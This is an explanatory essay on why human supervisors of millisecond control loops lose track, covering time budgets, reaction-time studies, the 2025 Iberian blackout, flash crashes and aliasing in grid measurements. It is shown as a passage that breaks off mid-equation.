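# Human supervision of control loops that act in milliseconds: how supervisors lose track, and how to design and test against it

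## Fast loops and the people who supervise them

A control loop is a cycle in which a machine measures a process, decides what to change, acts on the process and then measures again. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the set temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then compares again. Power stations, aircraft, chemical plants and share-trading programs also depend on control loops. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards agency, classes the industrial ones as operational technology, meaning programmable systems that detect or cause changes in the physical world by monitoring and controlling it.

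A loop's control period is the time one pass through it takes. A thermostat's may be minutes long, while a controller for electrical equipment may have a period of 10 milliseconds, or 100 passes a second. Between passes, a digital controller usually holds its last command steady even if the process changes, so engineers keep the period short enough that little can go wrong before the next pass.

Many such loops have a supervisor, a person who watches the loop and may change its goals, limit it or stop it. The supervisor also works in a cycle, looking at a display, working out what the readings mean, acting if something is wrong, and looking again seconds or minutes later. Engineers fit the loop's control period to the process, but the length of the supervisor's cycle depends mostly on factors such as how many panels one person has to watch and how fast people read and think.

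### A battery plant

A hypothetical battery plant keeps a grid's supply steady by feeding power in and drawing it out. The plant is run by a learned controller, which turns measurements into commands using a rule learned from data. Its control period is 10 ms. A screen in the control room samples the plant's power every 2 seconds, and the supervisor, who also watches other panels, looks at it every 20 seconds. The supervisor can change the power target, narrow the controller's operating range, or press a button that disconnects the plant.

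One day a fault makes the plant's power swing up and down 4.1 times a second (4.1 hertz), each swing larger than the last, and after 8 seconds the swings do damage. Late measurements can cause this. If readings reach the controller about an eighth of a second late, the power has gone through half a cycle by the time the correction arrives, so the correction pushes it further from its target. If the corrections are strong enough, the swings grow.

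| Event | Interval | Number in the 8 seconds before damage |
|---|---|---|
| Controller measures and acts | 10 ms | 800 |
| Power completes one swing | 0.24 s | about 33 |
| Screen takes a reading | 2 s | 4 |
| Supervisor looks at the panel | 20 s | 0 or 1 |

### Approving, watching and reviewing

The supervisor's options for dealing with the swing depend first on the job the plant's owner has given them. A person "in the loop" approves each action. As datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal, describes it, the AI suggests and a person validates or corrects before anything happens. A person "on the loop" watches the machine act and can stop it. In the distinction Human Rights Watch (2013) made for weapons, an armed drone that needs a human command to select a target and fire has a human in the loop, while a weapon that selects targets and fires by itself has a human on the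 loop if an operator can break off the engagement. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, uses "after the loop" for a third job, reviewing what the system did once the operation is over.

A supervisor in the battery plant can't approve every command, because 2,000 would be waiting at each look. In *Human Agency and Oversight*, the European Union's expert group on AI defines a person in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, and notes that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".

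Supervisors can still have a say over a fast loop if they approve a slower decision that governs it. The battery supervisor could approve the power target for the next hour and leave the 360,000 commands inside that hour to the controller. Weapons already work this way. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classes even a "fire and forget" homing missile as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator selected the target and that procedures make it likely the missile's seeker will find only that target. The loop that steers the missile to the approved target runs without the operator.

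The description "a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the same warning. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that merges sensor feeds and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, a person who approves the final strike may be supervising only the last step of a longer automatic process. The definitions used here come from the January 2023 edition of the directive. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

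Definitions of "on the loop" also differ on whether supervisors must be able to stop the system while it runs. The EU group's definition covers intervention during design and monitoring during operation, but it does not mention a power to stop the running system. The Department of Defense requires an "operator-supervised" weapon to give operators the ability to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which sets a deadline. By that standard, the battery plant is not a supervised system. Its stop button works whenever someone presses it, but nobody can count on pressing it within 8 seconds. The directive describes what designers intend the system to provide, so whether operators can actually intervene in time has to be tested.

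Reviewing afterwards has no such deadline, but it comes too late to save the equipment. An engineer who studies the record the next morning can still keep the controller switched off until somebody finds the fault. Where harm is small or reversible, that may be all the supervision a loop needs.

### What the supervisor has to know

A supervisor on the loop needs to know enough to decide when to press the button. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley's *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* defends the best-known model of it against critics. The model has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. The data must meet different requirements for each level.

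Supervisors can perceive a change only if the system measures it, displays it while the reading is still true, and makes it stand out enough for a busy person to notice. The battery screen shows the plant's power at one instant every two seconds, so the eight or so swings between readings don't appear on it.

A supervisor cannot understand the plant's state from a single number. A reading of 40 megawatts might be excellent or alarming, depending on the power requested, the controller's current objective and the temperature of the batteries. The supervisor has to combine these readings, so they must come from the same moment. If the power reading is two seconds older than the target beside it, the two together may describe a state the plant was never in. The supervisor also needs a mental model, a working idea of how the plant behaves. A learned controller makes this harder because nobody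 can simply look up the rule it follows.

To foresee the damage, the supervisor needs several readings in order, close enough together to show how the process is changing, and some knowledge of where such changes lead. In the battery plant, the warning sign is that each swing is larger than the one before. A person can see this only by comparing successive peaks, which four readings spread over 33 swings cannot show.

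Endsley also sorted errors by level, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applies the list to hospital incidents. At the level of perception, the list includes data that was hard to detect, data that the person failed to monitor, and data that was unavailable. The errors of understanding include using the wrong mental model and relying too much on default values. The errors of foresight include over-projection, which means extending a current trend too far. Several of these are lapses by the person, but unavailable data is a property of the equipment that vigilance can't compensate for. A problem at the level of perception can also look like an error of foresight, because a supervisor who carefully extends a trend will still be wrong if the display created the trend.

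Not everyone accepts the model. Some researchers have doubted that situation awareness is anything more than good performance at a particular task, and others prefer accounts in which awareness belongs to a whole team and its equipment. Endsley replies that these criticisms rest on misreadings. The dispute matters less for setting up supervision than it might seem, because whichever theory is right, a person who cannot see the swing, make sense of it or tell where it is heading has no good reason to disconnect the plant.

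### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, explained why being able to stop a fast machine can be of little use. He was arguing against the popular belief that because people build machines and put into them whatever comes out, they can change what a machine does at any time.

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but argued that to prevent a disaster, their understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance. Machines already acted much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished. They could still criticise it, but too late to change the outcome. Wiener gave the example of a car, which may hit the wall before the driver has seen the danger and braked.

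Drivers avoid most walls by looking far enough ahead. This is projection, the third level of Endsley's model of situation awareness, and it is how people can supervise systems that act faster than they do. It gives them time to respond only if there is an early visible sign of what is coming.

Wiener also wrote that human action is feedback action, meaning that people adjust what they do to what they perceive of its results. A person may therefore be able to change a machine's course but lack the information to know that they should. Wiener compared paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they get no reliable sense of where their limbs are. People with a stop button and no timely information are in the position of the patient with ataxia. When a machine handles its incoming data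 faster than they can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

One of Wiener's examples involves no fast machinery. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner is ruined because the bottles pile up faster than news about them arrives. Wiener concluded that such trouble arises wherever two controllers on very different time scales work together, whichever is faster. A control period of 10 ms is therefore not dangerous in itself. A fast loop that could do harm only over several days would leave a supervisor plenty of time, if the right information reached them.

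Wiener advised people using machines they cannot interrupt in time to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one they really want. In the battery plant, the important human decisions therefore come in the weeks before the fault, when engineers choose the controller's goals and the limits on what it may do. The paper contains no measurements of supervisors and no method for predicting when it will be too late to intervene. Its evidence was mostly draughts-playing programs, which could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. But the central point hardly needs an experiment, since it rests on comparing how long the harm takes with how long a person takes to learn of it and respond.

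### Too late, or wrong

Supervision of fast loops fails in two ways. The supervisor may see the situation correctly but too late, like the driver who sees the wall but has run out of time. Or the supervisor may have enough time but false or missing information, just as the patient with ataxia lacks accurate feedback from the legs.

A supervisor can have complete information about a fault and still get it too late to act. Suppose the battery plant's owner installs a screen that shows every measurement the controller takes, but the supervisor still looks only every 20 seconds. If a fault begins just after one look, it does its damage 12 seconds before the next, when the supervisor sees an accurate trace of the whole event.

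Suppose instead that the screen is the old one but the swing needs ten minutes to do damage. The supervisor looks at the panel 30 times before then and has ample opportunity to press a button. But readings taken two seconds apart can make a 4.1 hertz swing look like a slow drift, an effect called aliasing. If the screen shows two-second averages instead, the ups and downs nearly cancel and the line is almost flat. Either way, the supervisor sees no reason to stop the plant in any of the 30 looks.

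A false picture is harder to notice than a late response. Supervisors who respond too late find broken equipment and know that something went wrong with the timing, but a false flat line looks the same as the line on a good day. If the plant's archive keeps only the same two-second values, investigators will see a flat line too. Watching such a display for long periods also contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only watch automation lose awareness and skill.

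The two failures need different fixes, and fixing one can make the other worse. Averaging the measurements makes a display quicker to read but hides the swing. If the display shows every measurement, the swing is visible, but the supervisor has more to take in at each look. A designer who checks only whether the supervisor can respond fast enough, or only whether the display is accurate, will miss one of the failures.

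Current writing on AI includes both requirements but usually doesn't separate them. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, as the capacity to make informed choices within adequate timeframes. This is a good definition because "informed" rules out the false picture and "adequate timeframes" rules out the late one. Their rule for dividing decisions between people and machines is less helpful here because it considers risk but not speed. They would let AI decide alone on low-risk, routine tasks and have people make the final decision when the risk is high. The battery controller's commands can wreck expensive equipment, which is a reason to have a person decide, but it issues a hundred commands a second, so a person can't decide on each one. Whether direct supervision is possible depends on how long the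 harm takes to develop and what the supervisor can see in that time, so Liu and Xu overgeneralize when they conclude that it is impossible because autonomous systems act faster than people can react.

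## Work out how much time a person has

A loop's time budget is the time from the start of a fault to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. In the battery plant it is 8 seconds. To find out whether a person can supervise a loop directly, estimate the budget and subtract every delay between the start of the fault and the effect of the person's action:

1. Measurement: an instrument registers the change.
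2. Display: the reading reaches the screen.
3. Noticing: the supervisor looks at the screen or hears an alarm.
4. Understanding: the supervisor works out what the reading means.
5. Deciding: the supervisor chooses what to do.
6. Acting: the supervisor presses the button or phones someone who can.
7. Physical effect: the process responds.

The margin is B − (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₇), where B is the budget and t₁ to t₇ are the delays. If the margin is negative, the supervisor will be too late.

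The time budget should be based on the fastest plausible fault, and the delay estimates should cover slow responses as well as average ones. A screen that refreshes every 2 seconds adds 1 second on average but can add 2. Slow responses also tend to occur together, because an event that sets off forty alarms slows noticing, understanding and deciding. Adding up the slow value for every step is cautious, and if that total still leaves a comfortable margin, nobody needs a finer analysis.

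The available time starts when the fault occurs, which may be well before any sign of it is visible. The first swings in the battery plant are small enough to look like normal variation, so part of the 8 seconds has passed before even an attentive person could know that something is wrong.

### How quickly people respond

Laboratory reaction times give a lower bound for the human part of the sum. In a simple reaction, a person waits for one signal and makes one response. BioNumbers' *Reaction time*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, gives an average of 220 milliseconds (ms) for a simple reaction and 384 ms when people must respond to some signals and ignore others. Choosing between responses takes longer still. In experiments published in 1885, Merkel found an average of 187 ms with one alternative and 622 ms with ten.

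In the early 1950s, W. E. Hick and Ray Hyman showed that reaction time rises in a regular way with the number of alternatives. For n equally likely alternatives, the Hick-Hyman law is

RT = a + b log₂ n

where RT is the average reaction time, a is the time the task takes when there is nothing to choose, and b is the time added by each bit of information. As Psychology Software Tools, a maker of software for psychology experiments, explains, a yes-or-no response carries one bit and a choice among four carries two. When the alternatives are not equally likely, the sum −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ replaces log₂ n, where pᵢ is the probability of alternative i.

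A line through Merkel's two figures gives a = 187 ms and b = 435/3.32, or about 131 ms per bit. Doubling the number of possible responses therefore adds about an eighth of a second to the reaction time. Practice weakens this effect, and so does a natural match between signal and response. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes*, cite experiments in which eye movements took no longer to begin when there were more possible responses. A supervisor may therefore look at a warning light quickly, and most of the delay may come after that.

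All these times are well under a second. Using them directly in a time budget would be a mistake, because the people in the experiments sat ready and knew every possible signal and the right response to each. A supervisor six hours into a quiet shift has none of these advantages.

Studies of drivers taking over from an automated car come closer. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 of them in a 2019 meta-analysis and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and later when they had been holding a phone or looking at another task.

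These figures describe the first response, such as braking or turning the wheel. Regaining proper control takes much longer. In a 2014 driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steady their steering. Drivers who are still weaving after half a minute have probably not caught up with the situation, although steering is only an indirect measure of understanding.

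Which of the two times to budget for depends on what the supervisor has to do. If every alarm calls for pressing the same stop button, the time to a first response is a fair guide. If the right response depends on what has gone wrong, the supervisor must understand the situation first, and allowing only 3 seconds for that is unrealistic.

### The battery plant's margin

Suppose the battery supervisor needs 5 seconds to understand a bad reading and press the button, which is optimistic given the driving studies. The switch that disconnects the plant adds only a fraction of a second.

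| Delay | Average case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and display | 1 s | 2 s |
| Wait until the next look | 10 s | 20 s |
| Understanding, deciding and pressing | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 16 s | 27 s |
| Time budget | 8 s | 8 s |
| Margin | −8 s | −19 s |

In the slow case, the controller sends 2,700 commands between the start of the fault and the button press, and the last 1,900 go to a damaged plant.

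If the fault starts at a random moment relative to the screen's readings and the supervisor's looks, the total delay will, by luck, be less than 8 seconds about one time in ten. An owner who runs a single drill could hit one of those times and conclude that the arrangement works. The one-in-ten figure holds only if the supervisor recognises the swing from the first reading, which is very unlikely with the two-second screen, so the real chance is lower.

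Even if the supervisor looks every 5 seconds, the slow case still takes 12 seconds, which is too long. An alarm removes the wait for the next look, but if it uses the screen's readings and the supervisor takes a second to register it, the slow case is 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 seconds, which is all the time available. An alarm that uses the controller's own measurements and calls for one rehearsed response could bring the average down to 3 or 4 seconds. The slow drivers in the takeover studies suggest how often that would still fail, and the risk of such failures is the usual argument for an automatic limit that stops the plant without waiting for anyone.

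The owner can also give the person more time by running the plant at lower power or making the controller's corrections gentler. The swings may then take a minute to do damage instead of 8 seconds.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the electricity supply of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The case is useful here because the time operators had to act went from plenty to almost none as the event unfolded.

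The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth in alternating-current equipment without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power and raise it. Operators in Spain lower the voltage by manually connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

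The trouble began half an hour before the collapse, when power and voltage on the Iberian grid swung at 0.63 hertz, or once every 1.6 seconds, from 12:03 to 12:08. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account, traces this oscillation to a probable control fault at one solar plant. A slower oscillation, at about 0.2 hertz, followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with Iberia swinging against the far side of the European grid.

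Each episode lasted minutes, and the control room operators could deal with it. They reconnected transmission lines, cut exports to France and changed the operating mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. They also disconnected shunt reactors, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down. The oscillations died away, but more lines were now carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

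Between 12:22 and 12:32 the voltage rose but stayed within its limits. Operators started reconnecting reactors and decided to bring in more conventional power stations, which can adjust their reactive power continuously. The gas plant they chose needed an hour and a half to start. They had noticed a problem, understood part of it and made a decision in good time, but the last of the seven delays, the wait for the physical effect, was about nine times as long as the time they had left. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, points out that other grids often use hydroelectric plants to damp oscillations, and that the public reports don't explain why Spain didn't. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, which is a reason for some caution about its criticisms of the grid operator.

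According to pv magazine, the final report found that the operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying.

The final phase took less than 90 seconds, according to the sequence in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected on overvoltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more within the following two seconds. Each loss reduced absorption further and raised the voltage again. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:24 the system collapsed, 27 seconds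 after the Granada transformer disconnected.

At 12:32, reactors with about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity were connected. ENTSO-E's panel found that operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching takes too long. Voltages on the 400-kilovolt network were below 420 kV at 12:32, and some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. EPRI reports that the voltage in places rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. At that rate, a rise from 420 to 435 kV would take half a minute at most, which is a rough estimate of the time operators had. Several plants disconnected before the voltage reached the limit.

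Once the cascade was under way, no human could have responded in time. Red Eléctrica lists one burst of disconnections with gaps of 80, 27, 233, 200 and 40 ms. Four of the five gaps are shorter than the average simple reaction time. According to a passage of the final report that appears in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for only 16 seconds, which is too short to count as a voltage violation on the European incident scale, where the threshold is 30 seconds.

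Some automatic defences acted in time and still failed. Equipment disconnected customers as the frequency fell, as its designers intended. But they had designed it for a shortage of generation, and when a grid's voltage is already too high, disconnecting customers raises it further.

The panel found no single cause of Spain's blackout, and it would be wrong to blame slow operators for it. Besides the renewable plants' fixed settings and the manual reactors, the panel lists conventional generators that gave less voltage support than the rules expected, protective equipment set to disconnect plants too early, and a permitted voltage range that left little room before disconnection. Small solar installations that nobody could monitor also dropped out. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's view that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control, and that much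 more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, in which case the operators' speed in the last minute would not have mattered.

Nobody disputes that the last phase was too fast for manual switching, but some of this account is still in dispute. Red Eléctrica responded that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The evidence also has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no fault records, and that clocks at different sites did not agree well enough to settle the exact order of events.

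### Price swings shorter than a reaction

Some stock market events are over before a person can react. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, the preprint of a 2013 article), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted events in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day. Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 ms as 900 to 1,000 ms. Two of their examples lasted only 25 ms.

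Johnson and colleagues cite about 650 ms for a chess grandmaster to realise that the king is in checkmate, and about 1 second for people in many activities to notice a cue and physically react. They also found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second follow a power law, in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a fixed rule. The pattern breaks down when they include shorter events, at around 650 ms for crashes and 950 ms for spikes. They interpret this as the point where people no longer take part and trading programs interact only with one another. In their model, crashes happen when many programs use the same few strategies.

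The durations are solid evidence that nobody could have intervened. The explanation is weaker, because the data don't identify who traded, and a change in the distribution near human reaction time could have other causes. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) propose another cause in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They examined 5,140 events from four very volatile months, over a quarter of the total for the period, and found that about 68% began with intermarket sweep orders. Those events lasted 413 ms on average. An intermarket sweep order executes at once on one exchange, even if another exchange has a better price deeper in its list of orders. US rules protect only the best price at each exchange, so a large order can execute almost instantly against all the orders at worse prices. This explanation attributes the events to a market rule and doesn't require an ecology of competing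 machines.

Golub and colleagues could not classify 27.5% of their cases. They also chose to study turbulent months, so sweep orders may matter less in calm markets. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends the comparison to 2014 and 2021, considers single large orders from human traders as another possible source of these events, which no person can stop.

The dispute matters for prevention, since a regulator would change the order rules in one case and try to make strategies more varied in the other. It doesn't affect how much time a person has to stop a price swing partway through. But lasting losses may matter more than the swing itself, and where an exchange can cancel bad trades afterwards, a person may have hours to prevent them. When the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares in March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds. Nobody could halt the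 fall, but BATS still had time to withdraw the shares from trading later that day.

### Separation of time scales

Despite cases like these, people can supervise some loops that act in milliseconds. Drivers direct one whenever they brake hard on ice. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure on a wheel many times a second to stop it from locking, while the driver decides only whether to brake and how hard. Similarly, pilots of fly-by-wire aircraft use the stick to ask for a manoeuvre, and computers calculate how to move the control surfaces. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them without this help.

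Engineers call the principle separation of time scales. A fast inner loop tracks a target, and a slower outer loop, which can be a person, changes the target. If the inner loop settles long before the next change, the person can treat it as meeting each new target immediately.

A simple model shows how much faster the inner loop has to be. Suppose the battery plant's power z moves toward its target x according to

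dz/dt = (x − z)/τ

where τ is the time constant, a measure of how sluggish the plant is. After a sudden change of target, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ), so less than 1% of it is left after 5τ. If τ is 0.1 seconds, the plant has reached its new target for practical purposes in half a second. If the target instead moves steadily at a rate r, the power trails behind it by rτ. A target rising by 1 MW per second would leave the plant only 0.1 MW behind. A supervisor who sets the target once an hour can ignore the commands in between, as long as the model holds.

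The inner loop's worst behaviour must also have a limit. Anti-lock brakes can reduce the brake pressure the driver asks for but don't steer the car, and if the system fails, ordinary braking normally remains. In general, the fastest possible drift toward harm, multiplied by the person's total response time, must be smaller than the distance to harm.

By this test, the same loop can be easy to supervise for one kind of harm and impossible for another. Suppose a faulty controller starts emptying the battery, which holds enough energy for two hours at full power. Two hours is more than 260 times the supervisor's 27-second response time. But the same supervisor, watching the same controller, would respond too late to stop the 8-second swing. A plant therefore needs a separate time budget for each harm its owner cares about.

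Separation fails when the inner loop stops following its target. In the battery fault, the supervisor assumes that power equals the target, but it no longer does, and the swings grow at a speed set by the fast loop. The supervisor may have chosen a sensible target, and changing it may do nothing to stop the swings.

Supervision can also fail because the two loops start to run at similar speeds. If an aircraft's control surfaces cannot move as quickly as the pilot's commands require, the response lags, the pilot corrects again, and the corrections begin to add to the motion they are supposed to stop. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. Something related may have happened in the Spanish control room. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, including a ten-minute period in which operators disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. The software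 that predicts the effects of such changes typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so operators who switch that fast are relying on an analysis that does not include their latest changes. The public reports do not establish which tools the Spanish operators had or what those tools showed.

A third problem is the interaction between loops that behave well separately. The Spanish solar plants each followed a simple local rule, either holding a fixed ratio or disconnecting to protect themselves, and together they drove the voltage up faster than anyone could bring it down. Markets are an extreme case because, as Johnson and colleagues observe, they have no real-time controller. Traders each direct their own programs, but nobody sets a target for the price.

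Someone who directs a fast loop from outside therefore needs to know whether it is still following its target. In the battery plant, a suitable reading would be the largest gap between requested and delivered power since the supervisor last looked. The controller can calculate this from its own measurements every 10 ms.

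## Choose how often the process is measured

The largest gap between requested and delivered power is a useful reading only if the plant measures its power often enough to catch it.

Sampling means measuring a changing quantity at separate moments. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, and half that rate is the Nyquist limit. In principle, regular samples contain enough information to reconstruct any change slower than this limit. A faster change appears in the samples at a lower frequency than its true one. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wagon wheels in films seem to turn slowly backwards.

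The folding formula gives the false frequency:

apparent frequency = |f − k·fs|

Here f is the true frequency, fs is the sampling rate, and k is the whole number nearest to f/fs. The result always lies between zero and the Nyquist limit.

### What the battery screen shows

The battery screen takes a reading every 2 seconds, so fs is 0.5 Hz and the Nyquist limit is 0.25 Hz. For the 4.1 Hz swing, f/fs is 8.2 and k is 8, so the screen shows a swing at |4.1 − 8 × 0.5| = 0.1 Hz, or one every 10 seconds. The power completes 8.2 swings between readings, but only the extra fifth of a swing changes the value on the screen.

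Suppose the power swings steadily between 30 and 50 MW. Successive readings are then 40, 49.5, 45.9, 34.1, 30.5 and 40 MW. They trace a smooth, slow wave that doesn't look like an error. A supervisor who moves the power target to counter it is correcting a drift that does not exist.

A 4.0 Hz swing completes exactly eight cycles between readings, so every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the screen shows a flat line. The line can lie anywhere from 30 to 50 MW, depending on that point, so even the average may be wrong.

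Refreshing the screen more often does not help if the process is still measured only every 2 seconds. At that rate, a 4.1 Hz swing gives the same readings as a 0.1 Hz swing, as do swings at 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 Hz, and so on. No later calculation can determine which of them produced the readings. A faster display only redraws the same points, and joining them with a smooth curve makes the false wave look more convincing.

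The plant has to measure faster, and a moderate improvement may change nothing:

| Readings per second | Nyquist limit | Apparent frequency of the 4.1 Hz swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 Hz | 0.1 Hz |
| 1 | 0.5 Hz | 0.1 Hz |
| 4 | 2 Hz | 0.1 Hz |
| 5 | 2.5 Hz | 0.9 Hz |
| 8 | 4 Hz | 3.9 Hz |
| 10 | 5 Hz | 4.1 Hz |
| 100 | 50 Hz | 4.1 Hz |

An owner who pays for eight times as many readings, going from 0.5 to 4 a second, gets the same false picture.

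Ten readings a second give the right frequency but only about 2.4 readings per swing, and most of those miss the peaks. With n readings per swing, the highest reading can fall short of the true peak by a fraction of up to 1 − cos(π/n). For ten readings per swing that is 5%, which is small enough to see whether each swing is larger than the last. Ten per swing is a reasonable working rule. For the battery plant it means 41 readings a second, and the controller already takes 100.

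### A 23 hertz swing in Texas

Engineers at ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, encountered this problem at a cryptocurrency mining site in 2024. In September, they saw the site's power swinging by about 40 MW when it was drawing more than 300 MW (Meier, 2025, *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid*). On 25 October, its consumption fell by about 300 MW in 24 seconds (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads*).

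A phasor measurement unit (PMU), a grid instrument that here reported 30 computed values a second, showed the power swinging at 7.5 Hz before the drop, by 25 MW from peak to peak. A fault recorder, which stores the voltage and current waveforms themselves, showed a swing of about 23 Hz and 50 MW.

The folding formula accounts for the frequency. With f = 23 and fs = 30, the nearest whole number to f/fs is 1, and |23 − 30| = 7 Hz. A true frequency of 22.5 Hz would give exactly 7.5, so rounding could explain the half-hertz difference. No one could have identified 23 Hz from the PMU data alone, because swings at 7.5, 22.5, 37.5 and 52.5 Hz all look the same at 30 reports a second.

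The difference in size is less certain. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* by Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), attributes it to filtering inside the PMU. But Fan and colleagues date the 50 MW record to tests on 1 November, and Meier dates it to 28 October, so the two instruments may not have measured the same moment. Chatterjee's slides on the same work give the PMU's figure as 15 to 20 MW, not 25.

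The PNNL report gives the recorder's rate as 20 samples per cycle, "approximately 120 samples per second", but 20 samples per cycle on a 60 Hz grid is 1,200 samples per second. Meier's account and a later ERCOT presentation by Yazdanpanah (2025) both give 20 samples per cycle, so the error is in the per-second figure. At 120 samples per second, the grid's 60 Hz wave would be exactly at the Nyquist limit, and the recorder could not have captured it reliably.

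ERCOT's ordinary telemetry, which reports every few seconds, did show that something was wrong. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) puts the swings in that telemetry at about 40 MW, which is closer to the recorder's figure than the PMU's was. This is plausible because unfiltered samples of a fast swing land at random points between its top and bottom, so they show roughly how large the swing is but can't reliably show how fast it is.

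The frequency mattered because a turbine and its generator share a long shaft that twists slightly, like a stiff spring, and has its own natural frequencies. An electrical oscillation near one of those frequencies can amplify the twisting until the metal fatigues. Engineers who believed the 7.5 Hz figure would have checked the wrong frequency against the shafts of nearby generators.

ERCOT traced the problem to old firmware on some of the site's equipment and limited the site's consumption until its owner updated it. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, the swing appeared at 320 MW but not at 240 MW, and came from the control loop that holds the voltage steady inside the miners' power supplies. They tuned the loop's settings to reproduce the recording, so the match shows that this cause is possible but doesn't prove it.

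The grid voltage stayed almost flat in their results while the power swung, so an instrument that measured only voltage would have missed the event at any sampling rate. In the territory of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, a 14.7 Hz oscillation from a data center region was instead easiest to see in the voltage. Designers therefore need to decide which quantities to measure before they set the sampling rate.

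### What filters remove

An anti-aliasing filter protects against false slow swings by removing changes faster than the Nyquist limit. The filter has to act before the instrument samples the signal, or before the instrument discards most of its samples, because afterwards a false swing looks exactly like a real one.

The filter also hides the fast change. With a perfect filter, the battery screen would show a steady 40 MW while the power swung between 30 and 50 MW. This helps a supervisor who only needs to manage the average. But for a supervisor who is supposed to notice faults, it may be worse than the false drift, which at least gives a reason to investigate.

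Aminifar (2026) points out in *Impact Of PMU Reporting Rate on Oscillation Monitoring* that real filters are not perfect. They weaken a signal gradually more as its frequency rises, so they remove some of the wanted signal and let some of the unwanted signal through. In Texas this leak was useful, because a perfect filter in the PMU would have left no sign of the swing. Chatterjee and colleagues mention other cases in which false frequencies in PMU data alerted utilities to real problems. Supervision should not rely on such leaks, because their size varies from one instrument to another.

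A PMU filters the signal for a second reason. It samples the voltage and current thousands of times a second, then calculates the size and timing of the grid's 60 Hz wave. When the size of that wave swings at a frequency d, the result is mathematically the same as the original wave plus two weaker ones:

[1 + m cos(2πdt)] cos(2π·60t) = cos(2π·60t) + (m/2) cos(2π(60 + d)t) + (m/2) cos(2π(60 − d)t)

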